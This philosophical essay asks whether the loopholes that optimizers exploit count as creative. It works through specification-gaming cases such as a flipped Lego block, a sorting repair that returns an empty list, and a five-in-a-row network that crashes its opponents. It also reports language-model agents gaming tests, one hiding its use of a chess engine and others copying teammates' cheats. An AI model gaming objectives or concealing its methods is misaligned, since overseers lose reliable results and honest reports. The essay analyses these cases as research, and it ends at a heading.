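# Are the loopholes that optimizers find creative? Creativity theory applied to evolved and learned exploits

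## Optimizer loopholes and the definitions of creativity

Computer programs that search for high scores often reach them in ways their designers did not intend. Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that the program satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome people wanted. Some of them also call the results ingenious or creative. Philosophers and psychologists have spent decades working out what "creative" means, mostly with human artists and scientists in mind, and their theories give reasons both for and against applying the word to these results.

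*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from the AI company DeepMind, makes a well-known comparison between two machine behaviours. In one, the designers wanted a simulated robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the agent controlling the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking the blocks is fairly difficult, and the agent instead flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward.

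The other behaviour is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and in the second game it played the now famous Move 37. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's page on the project, puts the chance of anyone using that move at 1 in 10,000. It also quotes Lee, who had thought of the program as a calculator of probabilities until he saw this move: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

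Krakovna and colleagues attribute both behaviours to the same ingenuity, and the difference between them to the task specification, meaning the reward and the training environment. They say the agent's "creativity" leads to a desirable new solution such as Move 37 if the specification is correct, and to a flipped block if it is faulty. They place such solutions on a spectrum and add that they have no objective way to tell the desirable ones from the undesirable ones.

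*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), which reported the block experiment, describes the flip less warmly, listing it among several "unexpected failure cases". When Popov and colleagues rewarded only a finished stack, the agent learned nothing, because random movement of the simulated arm almost never produced one in the 7.5 seconds allowed per attempt. So they added partial rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the block and 0.25 for grasping it, with 1.0 for stacking it. Their program counted the block as grasped whenever it was at least 3 cm above the table, which they assumed could happen only if the arm was holding it. But one version of the program measured the height from the wrong point on the block, so flipping the block was enough to earn the grasping reward. In another failure case, the agent held on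 to the block and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived.

### How optimizers search

An optimizer is a procedure that searches for whatever scores highest on a given measure. Three kinds produce most of the behaviour at issue.

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate programs or designs. It changes them at random, by small mutations or by crossing two parents, then scores each candidate with a fitness function and breeds the next generation from the best. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, mentions an early program of this sort that evolved a procedure for sorting numbers. When nobody can write the fitness function, a person can select the candidates instead. Karl Sims's 1991 graphics program shows twelve images at a time, and a gallery visitor picks one or two to breed from.

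Reinforcement learning improves a single agent by trial and error. At each step *t* the agent receives the state of its surroundings, *x_t*, and responds with an action, *u_t*. A rule called the policy chooses the action, and the policy has adjustable parameters θ. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, *r*. Training adjusts θ so as to raise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r(x_t,u_t)\right],$$

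the average total reward over the runs that the policy produces, where the discount factor γ, typically a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Popov and colleagues also added random noise to the actions, so that the arm would try movements the policy did not yet favour. The formula contains no term for what the designers had in mind. If *r* pays 0.25 for a flipped block, a policy that flips the block beats one that fumbles a grasp, and training moves towards it.

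AlphaGo learned partly in this way. *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) describes how one of its neural networks first learned to predict expert moves from 28.4 million board positions, then played 30 million games against earlier versions of itself, adjusting to win more often. During a match, the program also simulates continuations from the current position. A built-in bonus for moves it has rarely examined leads it to explore moves beyond those its training favors.

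A language-model agent is a neural network that generates text, joined to software that carries out some of that text as commands, such as opening a file or running a test. Its search happens on two timescales, first when developers train the model, often by reinforcement learning, and then within a single task, when the agent tries something, reads the result and tries again. An automatic check on the finished work often measures success.

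### Objectives, intentions and loopholes

The *objective* is the measure that the designers programmed or rewarded, whether a fitness function, a reward or a test. The *designer's intent* is the outcome they wanted, written down or not. A *loophole* is a gap between the two, and an *exploit* is a solution that scores well by using a loophole. In the block task, the objective measured height, the designers wanted the blocks stacked, and flipping a block was the exploit.

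A loophole can also arise when the actual rules differ from those the designers assumed. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designer had made a wrong assumption about the simulator's physics. They note that such assumptions often concern details nobody thought about, and that a better algorithm can make the problem worse because it may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. They had collected around 60 cases by 2020, and Joel Lehman and colleagues have published a collection of surprises from evolutionary computation.

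Language-model agents also game specifications. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which unintended actions score highly. Every model tested exploited most of these settings at non-negligible rates, and reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate substantially. In December 2026 the safety firm Gray Swan tested leading models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that their gaming rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

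Such figures depend on knowing what the designer intended, which the instructions sometimes leave unclear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which the prompt tells OpenAI's Astra that evaluators want to measure "your ability" to beat the best chess programs. In all 20 runs, the agent used a chess engine that it found in its environment, and it never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of ability as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning, engine use fell to 0 of 5 runs. Hoang argues that a model whose developers trained it to use tools could plausibly count those tools as part of its ability. Five runs are few, but the change is large enough to suggest that the original wording led to much of the engine use. If so, it is unclear whether the first 20 games contained exploits or merely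 a solution that the evaluators had failed to rule out.

### What makes something creative

People call persons, processes and products "creative". Most definitions start from the product, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). The most widespread among psychologists is the standard definition, which requires both originality and effectiveness, as Kim and Runco state it in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. Versions of it go back to the 1950s. Others write "novelty and value", or replace effectiveness with usefulness, fit, or appropriateness to the task. The second condition excludes things that are merely odd. A random string of letters may be new, but nobody would call it creative, and Kant had already observed that nonsense can be original.

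Some definitions of creativity have three conditions instead of two. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, Simonton (2012) argues that creativity researchers have neglected the question of what they mean by creativity, and proposes three criteria modelled on patent law, which requires an invention to be new, useful and non-obvious. Margaret Boden, the cognitive scientist whose theory has most influenced research into computer creativity, also uses three. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the opening of her 2004 book *The Creative Mind*, she says that to be creative is to be able to produce ideas or objects that are surprising and valuable as well as new. She deliberately leaves "valuable" open. It can mean interesting, useful, beautiful, simple or richly complex, and she doubts that anyone could list all its senses.

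An idea can be new to the person who has it without being new to the world. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. Boden calls an idea *P-creative* (P for psychological) if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and *H-creative* (H for historical) if it meets those conditions and nobody has had it before. She considers P-creativity more basic, because an explanation of how people come up with new ideas has to cover the girl as well as Shakespeare. The distinction also applies to programs. The BACON programs, which extracted laws from old experimental data, arrived at Kepler's third law centuries after Kepler, and Boden counts that as P-creative. Another program designed a three-dimensional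 silicon chip that won a patent, which suggests that the design was H-creative.

Boden's distinction separates exploits that look alike from outside. Turning a block upside down is not new in human history, but Popov and colleagues did not supply the trick, so it was new to the agent within that training run. Move 37 was arguably new in history as well. A copied exploit has neither kind of novelty, however well it scores. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies teams of language-model agents that could see one another's submissions. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty, while 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat. Even the agents that cheated with an empty record are a doubtful case, because the same trick may have appeared in their training text.

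### Conceptual spaces and three kinds of creativity

Besides defining creativity, Boden's theory describes how new ideas arise. Its central notion is the *conceptual space*, a structured style of thinking that a social group shares and values, such as a school of painting, a theory of molecules, a national cuisine or the game of chess. Generative rules, often unstated, determine what belongs to the space, much as English syntax determines which strings of words are sentences. Some spaces are so small that people have explored them completely, as with the possible moves in noughts and crosses, while others, such as the space of limericks, are too large for anyone to exhaust.

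*Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Examples include comparing the atom to a solar system and Shakespeare's description of sleep as knitting. The link between the ideas has to make sense to us, so picking pairs at random is not enough. Boden's term is "combinational", but many who use her theory write "combinatorial" to mean the same thing, including Franceschelli and Musolesi (2021) in *Creativity and Machine Learning*.

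*Exploratory* creativity means finding what the rules of an existing space already allow. Boden compares it to leaving the motorway for a small road you have never noticed and coming to a village that may surprise you, even though it was already on the map. She insists that exploration is not second-rate, since nearly all professional artists and scientists spend most of their time on it.

In *transformational* creativity, someone alters or drops one of the rules that define the space of ideas, so that ideas become possible that nobody could have generated before. Boden's standard example is the nineteenth-century chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who proposed that benzene is a ring. To do so, he had to change the rule that every organic molecule is basically a string of carbon atoms with two ends, and allow the string to close. This opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry, which other chemists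 explored for many years.

Each kind surprises us in a different way. A new combination surprises us because it is improbable, like an outsider winning the Derby. An idea found within a known space surprises us because we had not realised that the space contained it. A transformation astonishes us, a stronger reaction, because the idea had seemed impossible.

Boden concedes that there is no sharp line between exploration and transformation. Any change of rule, however trivial, makes some structure possible that was impossible before, so a strict reading would count even an amateur painter's small departure from a lesson as transformation. She prefers to count superficial changes as exploration and reserve "transformation" for changes to something fundamental, so each case requires a judgement. Geraint Wiggins, who formalized the theory, treats transformation as exploration of a space of possible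 rules.

### Three points in dispute

Applying these definitions to a flipped block raises disagreements about whose judgement of value counts, which space the optimizer is searching, and whether it must understand what it does.

The value of an exploit depends on who is judging it. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an exploit is a good sign to someone developing learning algorithms, who wants an agent that achieves whatever objective it receives, but a failure to someone who needs blocks stacked. The standard definition of creativity requires effectiveness without specifying at what or for whom. Boden holds that because value is part of the meaning of "creative", identifying creativity takes social judgement as well as science, and that many arguments about creativity are fundamentally about value.

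Whether an exploit counts as exploration or transformation depends on which conceptual space is chosen. Popov and colleagues had imagined only ways of raising a block that involved holding it. The flip lies outside that set, but it was possible in the simulator before training began. Move 37 in Go raises the same difficulty, since it broke no rule of the game but departed from professional custom. A Go proverb recommends the fourth line of the board for influence and the third for territory, and AlphaGo played on the fifth. Halina takes the conceptual space of Go to be the way people think about the game, and so argues that AlphaGo transformed it. Hassabis sets a higher bar for true invention, which is devising a game as deep and elegant as Go.

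The last disagreement is about whether creativity depends on how a product was made. A snowflake can be new and beautiful, but several philosophers deny that it is creative because no agent made it, and some of them require that the maker act intentionally. Most psychologists who use the standard definition impose no such condition. Boden considers whether a computer could "really" be creative a philosophical question with no clear answer at present, and sets it aside to study what programs can do. Halina's examination of AlphaGo shows how far a program's performance can exceed its understanding. The program that beat Lee Sedol cannot successfully play Tibetan Go, a variant that awards extra points for holding all four corners, though human players can typically adapt to such changes. A theorist who requires general understanding for creativity therefore cannot call either Move 37 or the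 flipped block creative.

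## The case that a loophole is creative because it is new and it works

The simplest argument that an exploit can be creative uses only the standard definition of creativity. If a solution is original and effective, it is creative, regardless of what produced it or whether anyone wanted it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) applies the definition this way to evolutionary algorithms. The paper, which appeared in a journal in 2020, collects stories that researchers in the field had mostly told one another in laboratories and at conferences.

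### How Lehman and colleagues collected their cases

Few of these stories had been published, because a researcher whose program exploits a bug usually fixes the bug, repeats the experiment and reports only the final version. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic therefore sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists. From 90 submissions they chose 32 anecdotes, covering the work of more than 50 researchers, and made everyone behind a chosen submission a co-author. The accounts are therefore first-hand, which makes their details more trustworthy. They cannot show how often such surprises happen, because the organisers chose them for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. To find that out, the organisers suggest surveying researchers.

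The anecdotes fall roughly into four groups. In the first, the fitness function fails to capture what the researcher wanted. For example, researchers used GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving it, on a program that sometimes sorted numbers wrongly. Their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. The second group contains bugs in software or hardware that evolution exposed. The third contains legitimate solutions that went beyond what anyone expected. One team wanted a six-legged simulated robot to move fast without its feet touching the ground, which they thought impossible, and the algorithm produced a robot that flipped over and walked on its elbows. In the fourth, digital evolution arrives at something familiar from biology. In Tom Ray's system Tierra, short self-copying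 programs gave rise to parasites that reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code.

Lehman and colleagues call the elbow-walking robot legitimate and the empty list a loophole, but their definition of creativity does not distinguish between them. They adopt the standard definition, partly to avoid what they call a "semantic and philosophical quagmire", and acknowledge that others define the word differently. They also argue that it would be parochial not to call biological evolution creative. Evolution has produced wings and ways of drawing energy from sunlight, and if a human engineer had invented these, everyone would call the engineer creative.

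This argument has a gap, because people who praise the engineer may be assuming that the engineer meant to build a wing. The paper's second comparison is closer to exploits. People often call lawyers creative when they find subtle loopholes in the law, and digital evolution also satisfies the letter of a fitness function while missing its spirit. The comparison makes it hard to deny that a solution is creative merely because it defeats the purpose of a rule. It is weaker support for the claim that an algorithm can be creative, since a lawyer understands the law and is trying to help a client.

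Lehman and colleagues chose the stories in the collection because they were surprising, but surprise is not part of the definition of creativity. They define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from what one expected, whether the expectation came from intuition, experience or theory. They stress that it is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. An algorithm can surprise the person who wrote it because the only way to find out what many programs will do is to run them. Readers may still find an exploit obvious once they know the explanation, and Lehman and colleagues warn them against this hindsight bias.

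Boden makes surprise one of the three conditions of creativity. If surprise in her definition meant the experimenter's reaction, the same exploit could be creative in one laboratory and uncreative in another. Lehman and colleagues report that seasoned researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, although they still get comical results in new experiments. An exploit that astonishes a student might therefore not surprise the supervisor. The two-part definition avoids this problem because an exploit can be original and effective whether or not anyone expected it.

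### Winning at five-in-a-row by exhausting memory

One anecdote shows in detail how the definition works. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate class on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin. For the final project, the students' programs competed at five-in-a-row, a larger relative of noughts and crosses, on a board without edges. The students could use any technique, and most submitted programs that searched through possible moves. One entry used a neural network produced by SANE, an evolutionary method that researchers had earlier applied to the board game Othello.

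The network took in the board position and output the coordinates of its next move. On an endless board those coordinates can be any size, so the network's designer used output units with an exponential function, which turns moderate inputs into very large outputs. The ordinary exponential function, for example, turns 5 into about 148 and 14 into about 1.2 million. As a side effect, the network could also output moves very far from the play.

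Evolution then favoured networks that made such a move immediately, because they won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include each new move. A program that stores every square of a board a million squares wide and high needs to store a trillion squares. The opponents ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

The move was original in the sense of Boden's P-creativity, since nobody had given the tactic to the network. The designer's encoding made it possible by accident. The move was also effective against these opponents, though a stone a million squares away would have been a wasted turn against a program that kept only a list of the occupied squares. That does not count against it much, because a trap in chess also works only on some opponents. The move was surprising too, since people had to work out afterwards why the network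 was winning.

The move therefore meets all three criteria, provided that "effective" means effective at winning matches. If it means effective at playing five-in-a-row, the wins don't show that the network could play at all. The same difficulty is clearer with GenProg's empty list, which passed the software tests but left the user with a program that could not sort anything. Lehman and colleagues do not say whether a solution has to meet the measured goal or the intended one.

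### Livingston's account of creative means

In *Explicating ‘creativity’*, the philosopher Paisley Livingston doubts that everyone who uses the word "creativity" has the same concept in mind, and he looks for a meaning useful in systematic enquiry. He proposes that creative actions show originality in devising an effective means to some end.

Livingston explains originality by comparing three high jumpers. In 1961 the Russian Valeriy Brumel became the first to clear 2.23 metres, using the straddle technique that other jumpers already used. Richard Fosbury devised a new technique, turning his back to the bar just before take-off, and won Olympic gold with it in 1968. The Canadian Debbie Brill independently developed a similar technique about two years after Fosbury devised his, and became her country's champion. All three wanted to jump as high as possible within the rules. Livingston considers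 it obvious that Brumel's jump was exceptional but not creative, because he reached a new height by a familiar means. Fosbury and Brill were both creative, and Brill's achievement was no less creative for coming after Fosbury's.

On Livingston's account, a record score alone does not make an optimizer's solution creative. An agent that beats every earlier score by refining a known strategy resembles Brumel. The network that won by a distant first move is closer to Fosbury, since it found a different way of winning that the rules happened to permit. Livingston does not discuss optimizers, so these comparisons extend his theory to them.

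He sums up the account in what he calls a minimal condition. Suppose that an agent *A* successfully performs an action of some kind, α, by using a means *M*. The action is creative just in case:

1. it is the first time that *A* has used *M* to perform an action of kind α, and
2. *A* uses *M* intentionally, and this use does not depend on *A*'s knowing that someone else had already used *M* for such an action.

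The second clause rules out copying, including copying that the agent is unaware of. Livingston considers the possibility that Brill had heard of Fosbury's jump, forgotten about it and later rediscovered it. He would not count her rediscovery as original if it depended causally on what she had heard, perhaps through some unconscious process. By the same test, a language model's exploit is not original if it depended causally on the model's training text, though this is usually hard to establish.

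The word "successfully" makes effectiveness part of the condition. Livingston imagines someone who is the first to play an elaborate but hopeless chess opening, advancing the rook and bishop pawns. He would not call these moves creative because, although they are new, they don't help to reach checkmate. He treats creative failures as partial successes. Some early flying machines produced enough lift to leave the ground, then crashed because nobody could steer them. In his view, they were creative in how they produced lift, since that part worked.

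Livingston argues that an invention can be creative even if its end is terrible. He imagines a sadistic torturer who builds a device that inflicts unprecedented pain in a new way, and he judges the invention creative but evil. He sees no reason why an effective means to an evil end must also be an effective means to a good one. He then changes the example so that even the torturer does not value what he is doing, and is driven by impulses he cannot control. The devices still work, and Livingston still considers them creative. He therefore rejects honorific accounts, on which only what is good or serves a good end counts as creative. He requires only instrumental value, meaning that the means is effective for its end.

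The goal can also be silly. Livingston thinks a beginner who tries to lose at chess, and works out that bringing the king out early helps, has done something mildly creative. He adds that a stricter theorist could require the solution to work better than what the average member of some relevant group would manage.

### What the account implies for exploits

If the end is to score well on the objective, many exploits easily satisfy the effectiveness part of Livingston's condition. Flipping the block earned the reward, and the empty list passed the tests. The designers wanted something else, but that doesn't matter here, just as it doesn't matter that nobody but the torturer wants his device to exist. If someone says the empty list isn't creative because it is useless to the programmer, they are judging it by the programmer's end. By that standard, it is like the hopeless chess opening, a new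 means that does not work.

Livingston's examples suggest that a means should be judged by the goal of the agent who devises it. The chess opening fails to achieve its inventor's goal, and the torture device achieves the torturer's. If the optimizer is treated as the agent, its objective is the only goal available, so a loophole only has to advance that objective to count as effective. It may still be only slightly creative. Returning an empty list is a fairly obvious way to avoid having numbers out of order, and it probably ranks near the beginner who loses at chess. The distant move in five-in-a-row seems to rank higher, since it exploited how other programs stored the board, which the network never observed.

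But Livingston's condition requires the agent to use the means intentionally. An evolutionary algorithm copies, varies and selects networks, and none of these steps includes an intention to crash an opponent. Lehman and colleagues themselves say that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. So under the condition as written, evolution did nothing creative when it produced the winning network, even if the move was new and effective.

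A person might supply the missing intention. Livingston allows inventors to include random elements in the creative process, so an engineer who bred thousands of antennas, recognised a good one and intentionally used it would be creative. This helps much less with exploits, because the people running the algorithm did not intend them. Popov and colleagues wanted their simulated arm to stack blocks, and they did not use the flipping of a block as a means to anything. On Livingston's account, then, exploits can serve acceptable ends, but most of the processes that find them are not creative.

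Livingston's arguments about value, however, depend little on the requirement of intention. The torturer shows that a creative means can serve a bad end, and the chess opening shows that it must serve some end. Both points would still hold if he replaced "intentional use" with a weaker phrase such as "use that is no accident". In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) list Livingston among the defenders of intentional agency and argue for abandoning it as a necessary condition for creativity. They think people call evolution creative because it has repeatedly produced new and original organisms, which suggests an ability rather than a fluke. The psychologist Mark Runco instead proposes updating the standard definition because AI output can be original and effective. He considers authenticity and intentionality the most useful additions for telling human creativity from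 the artificial kind.

### A definition without value

Some theorists think that creativity doesn't require even instrumental value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, in which an elaborate torture device kills its victims before they have suffered much. The device is useless even to the torturer, but Hills and Bird hold that it may still be creative if it is new and its maker produced it in the right way, so the problem of process remains.

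Dorin and Korb (2009), in *Improbable Creativity*, remove both value and the mental requirements. They start from what they call a framework, a procedure with some randomness in it that generates patterns. Minimalism is a framework for producing art, and evolution is one for producing organisms. Creativity is then the introduction and use of a framework that is relatively likely to produce patterns that earlier frameworks would produce only with a smaller probability. For a pattern *x*, the comparison is between two probabilities:

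$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

Dorin and Korb (2012) illustrate this with chairs in *Creativity Refined*. A traditional designer nearly always produces a square platform with a leg at each corner. A radical designer introduces a creative framework if their method regularly produces chairs that the traditional method almost never would. If the radical method had come first, the traditional one would have been creative relative to it. A new framework is more creative the less likely its patterns were under the old frameworks, and it is highly creative if those patterns were previously impossible.

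Dorin and Korb allow any search for the new framework, however dull, including a brute-force or uniformly random one. They reject the objection that creativity requires human understanding, because that requirement would settle by definition whether evolution, animals or computers can be creative, a question they want to answer with evidence.

The five-in-a-row network meets this definition, which does not require intention. Programs that search for good moves near the existing stones would almost never open a million squares away, but the evolved network did so regularly. The definition applies first to the network, because the network is the new procedure for generating moves. Whether the evolutionary algorithm that produced it was creative is a separate question. That algorithm is a framework for generating frameworks, so the answer depends on how likely earlier methods were to produce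 such networks.

Dorin and Korb have historical reasons for leaving out value. Critics and colleagues long underestimated the work of women in art and science, and it would be perverse to conclude that this made the work less creative. Van Gogh and Copernicus were unpopular while doing their most important work. They argue that whatever makes an activity creative must belong to the activity and cannot arrive after it has ended. This is a good argument against making creativity depend on recognition, but it has much less force against Livingston's condition, because a means can be effective before anyone appreciates it, as Copernicus's theory was.

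Dorin and Korb's definition does not require effectiveness, so it needs another way to exclude nonsense. They argue that monkeys typing at random would not be creative even if they produced an original sonnet, because other existing random processes had the same tiny chance of producing it. They give a related answer about Racter, a program that filled sentence templates with randomly chosen words. Its prose seemed original at first but soon became boring, because its random choices stayed within a narrow range that readers quickly exhausted.

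These answers exclude randomness, but they do not exclude reliable nonsense. Suppose a program always prints the same meaningless string of forty letters. A monkey hitting letter keys at random would type that string with a probability of about 1 in 4 × 10^56, and the program prints it every time, so the ratio of the two probabilities is enormous. Dorin and Korb could reply that in their theory patterns are things that representations express, and that a meaningless string expresses nothing. But they count a pseudo-random number generator as a framework, and they have applied their measure to abstract textures, so this requirement cannot exclude much. The five-in-a-row network raises the same problem. A program with a typing error could also open a million squares away every time, and always lose. Its move is the same as the network's and just as improbable, so under the definition it is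 equally creative.

Dorin and Korb accept some surprising cases. They suggest that elephants that paint, and bowerbirds that arrange shells and bones to attract mates, are probably not individually creative. They still count the birth of such an animal as a creative event if the animal can generate unique or improbable patterns. In a footnote, they extend this to the birth of any human being, including one who never introduces a new framework.

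Some evidence suggests that their measure follows ordinary judgements of creativity. Kowaliw, Dorin and McCormack invited visitors to a gallery, and later to a website, to evolve images. Each person chose one of sixteen textures, and the program bred sixteen more from it. Fifteen of these came from ordinary mutation and crossover. The sixteenth was random for some users, as different from its parent as possible for others, and selected with a simplified version of the creativity measure for the rest. Users in this last group rated the suggested images as more creative, and the final image as more novel, than users in the random group did. In the creativity-measure group, 55% felt they could control the quality of the images, compared with 40% in the maximum-difference group and 31% in the random group.

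The experiment does not show that creativity is independent of value, because users picked the parent of every generation. The program used the measure to propose variations on images that people had already chosen. Without their choices, it might have filled the screen with improbable images that nobody wanted to look at.

Dorin and Korb would not consider that a refutation. They propose "valued creativity" as a separate, useful concept, and they see a use for disvalued creativity too. By their definition, the distant move was creative once the network began to play it regularly. Whether it was also valued depends on who is judging, the student who entered the network or the students whose programs crashed.

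## The case that a loophole fails the requirement of value

Most theorists, unlike Dorin and Korb, hold that nothing is creative unless it has some kind of value. That gives anyone who doubts that exploits are creative a short argument:

1. Whatever is creative is valuable.
2. An exploit, by definition, misses what the designer valued.
3. Therefore no exploit is creative.

GenProg's empty list shows why the view that a loophole lacks value is appealing, since it seems odd to praise a repair program for leaving the software more broken than before.

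### Why creativity might require value

People use "creative" as a term of praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with "progress". We call a change progress only when it is for the better, and defenders of the value condition say that, likewise, something novel is creative only when it has value. The philosopher Dustin Stokes would leave value out of the definition because it explains nothing, just as hearing that a carburettor is useful tells you nothing about how it works. But a condition can be necessary without explaining anything. Being a man, for example, is necessary for being a bachelor but explains little about bachelors.

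Boden gives a more practical reason for caring about value. A computer can easily go on combining stored concepts in new ways forever, but it is hard to make it produce interesting combinations and discard the rest. She describes JAPE, a program that makes punning riddles by searching a network of more than 30,000 units. Its programmers had to give it rules that define what is appropriate for each type of joke, because without them it would only pull random combinations from the network.

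Boden thinks standards of this kind come from society. Social selection determines which new ideas are accepted, much as natural selection determines which new organisms survive. She says the criteria for judging scientific ideas are fairly stable, while those for art and fashion are not.

Some exploits fail badly by the stable criteria. In one story collected by Lehman and colleagues, Marc Schoenauer tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. Evolution found layouts that scored very highly on his fitness function, a standard criterion in geology, but the layouts were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks. An expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could regard them as a solution. In another story, William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms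 at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this, but the algorithm then violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, in *Creativity and Genius*, gives experts a still larger role. He argues that creativity appears only in the relation between a person, a cultural domain such as music or mathematics, and a social field, and is not located in anyone's mind. As California State University, Northridge's *Gatekeepers of the Creative Domains* explains, the field consists of the domain's gatekeepers, who in art include critics, teachers and museum curators. On this model, we recognise a person's creativity only when the gatekeepers accept the new work into the domain. The expert who rejected the piles of rock was acting as a gatekeeper, so the layouts would not count as a creative contribution to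 geology, however well they scored.

Csikszentmihalyi came to this view partly from studying a group of men and women. Twenty years later, several of the men had achieved outstanding recognition but none of the women had. He attributed the difference to obstacles outside the individual. This can also count against his model, because Dorin and Korb's objection to relying on recognition applies to gatekeepers too.

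The model does not exclude optimizers as such, because a field can accept what they produce. Work from the Innovation Engine, an algorithm that evolves images, was entered in a competitive student exhibition at the University of Wyoming. The judges accepted 35.5% of the submissions and gave awards to 21.3%, including the evolved work.

### Honorific accounts

An honorific account requires that a creative thing be good or serve a good end, so acceptance by experts is not enough. The philosopher David Novitz defended two versions. In 1999 he proposed that creative acts must be intended to have real value to some people, and must have the potential to be of such value. In 2003 he argued that deliberately harmful acts cannot be creative, because they are destructive, and creation and destruction exclude each other.

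Novitz's 1999 condition requires that a creative act be intended to be valuable. If an optimizer has no intentions, this excludes the flipped block, but it also excludes Move 37, so the reason has little to do with loopholes. A defender could point to the intentions of the people at DeepMind, who wanted strong moves. They did not intend this particular move, though, so the defender would have to accept a general intention to produce something valuable. Popov and colleagues also had that general intention when they trained the arm that flipped the block, so a lack of intention would no longer exclude the flipped block.

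Livingston criticises both versions. He thinks the later argument confuses two senses of "destructive", since a torture device can cause great pain without literally destroying its victim. He also cites Matthew Kieran's remark that it is good to destroy some bad things. His objection to the earlier condition is a dilemma about his sadistic torturer. If the device has "real value" to the torturer who plans to use it, the condition is too weak to be honorific. If it has none, the device still looks creative, so it is a counterexample.

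The same dilemma arises for the flipped block, which Krakovna and colleagues consider good news for a researcher who develops learning algorithms. If being good news for the researcher counts as real value, the block passes this part of Novitz's test. If it doesn't, Novitz needs to say why the researcher's interests count for less than those of someone who wants a tower of blocks.

Another honorific argument starts from the old doctrine that nobody can fully possess one virtue while lacking the others. If creativity is a virtue, an evil act cannot be creative. Livingston replies that this argument assumes creativity is a virtue, which is what it needs to prove. Aristotle, a major source of the doctrine, allowed that both villains and people of practical wisdom can be clever, and creativity might be like cleverness. The comparison suits exploits well, since people often call them clever while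 complaining about them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a compromise from Berys Gaut, in which a creative thing need not be good but must be good of its kind. A new torture device can be creative, for example, if it is good as a method of torture. For exploits, this leaves open which kind is relevant, since flipping a block is a good way to raise its bottom face but a hopeless way to build a tower.

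Hills and Bird reject the first step of the argument. In *Against creativity* they call it a mistake to define creativity as a disposition to produce valuable ideas, and define it in terms of imagination instead. They think greater creativity often makes it harder to produce anything valuable. Sánchez-Dorado (2020), in *Novel & worthy*, disagrees with them, arguing that creativity is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "courageous".

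The disagreement may not matter much here. Even if Sánchez-Dorado is right and the first step of the argument is true, that step requires only that a creative thing have some kind of value. Anyone making the argument must still show that exploits have none.

### Who decides what an exploit is worth

The second step may not hold for every loophole, though it can look true by definition. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), for example, defines reward hacking as exploiting flaws, ambiguities or unintended shortcuts in a reward function in ways that are "misaligned with the designer's original goals". Under this definition, specification gaming always disappoints the designer in some respect. But a solution that exploits a wrong assumption about the rules might give the designer exactly what they asked for, by a method they thought was ruled out.

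Even for specification gaming, the argument works only if "valuable" has the same meaning throughout, and at least three evaluators could supply that meaning.

If a solution's value depends only on the objective, then every exploit has value, because a solution that scored badly would not be an exploit. In that case, the second step does not help the argument.

If the designer instead decides what has value, the second step is true of specification gaming, but the first step then means that nothing can be creative unless it gives the designer what they wanted. None of the theorists discussed above believes this. Boden leaves the judgment to a whole society, Csikszentmihalyi leaves it to the experts in a domain, and Novitz requires real value to some people, who may be anyone. A student who ignores the exam question and writes a brilliant essay on something else may deserve to fail the exam,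 but the essay can still be creative.

If the wider community decides what is valuable, Boden and Csikszentmihalyi again support the first step. But the conclusion no longer follows, because the second step is only that the exploit failed its designer. The argument seems convincing because readers can easily take the first step to be about the community's judgment and the second to be about the designer's.

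One could repair the argument by adding that whatever fails its designer is worthless to everyone else, but this is often rather than always true. Schoenauer's impossible rocks are probably worthless to everyone. But suppose a fraudster trains a program to empty bank accounts and rewards it for each account it reports as empty. If the program learns to file false reports, it has gamed its specification and failed its designer, but the account holders are much better off.

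### Formal definitions of reward hacking

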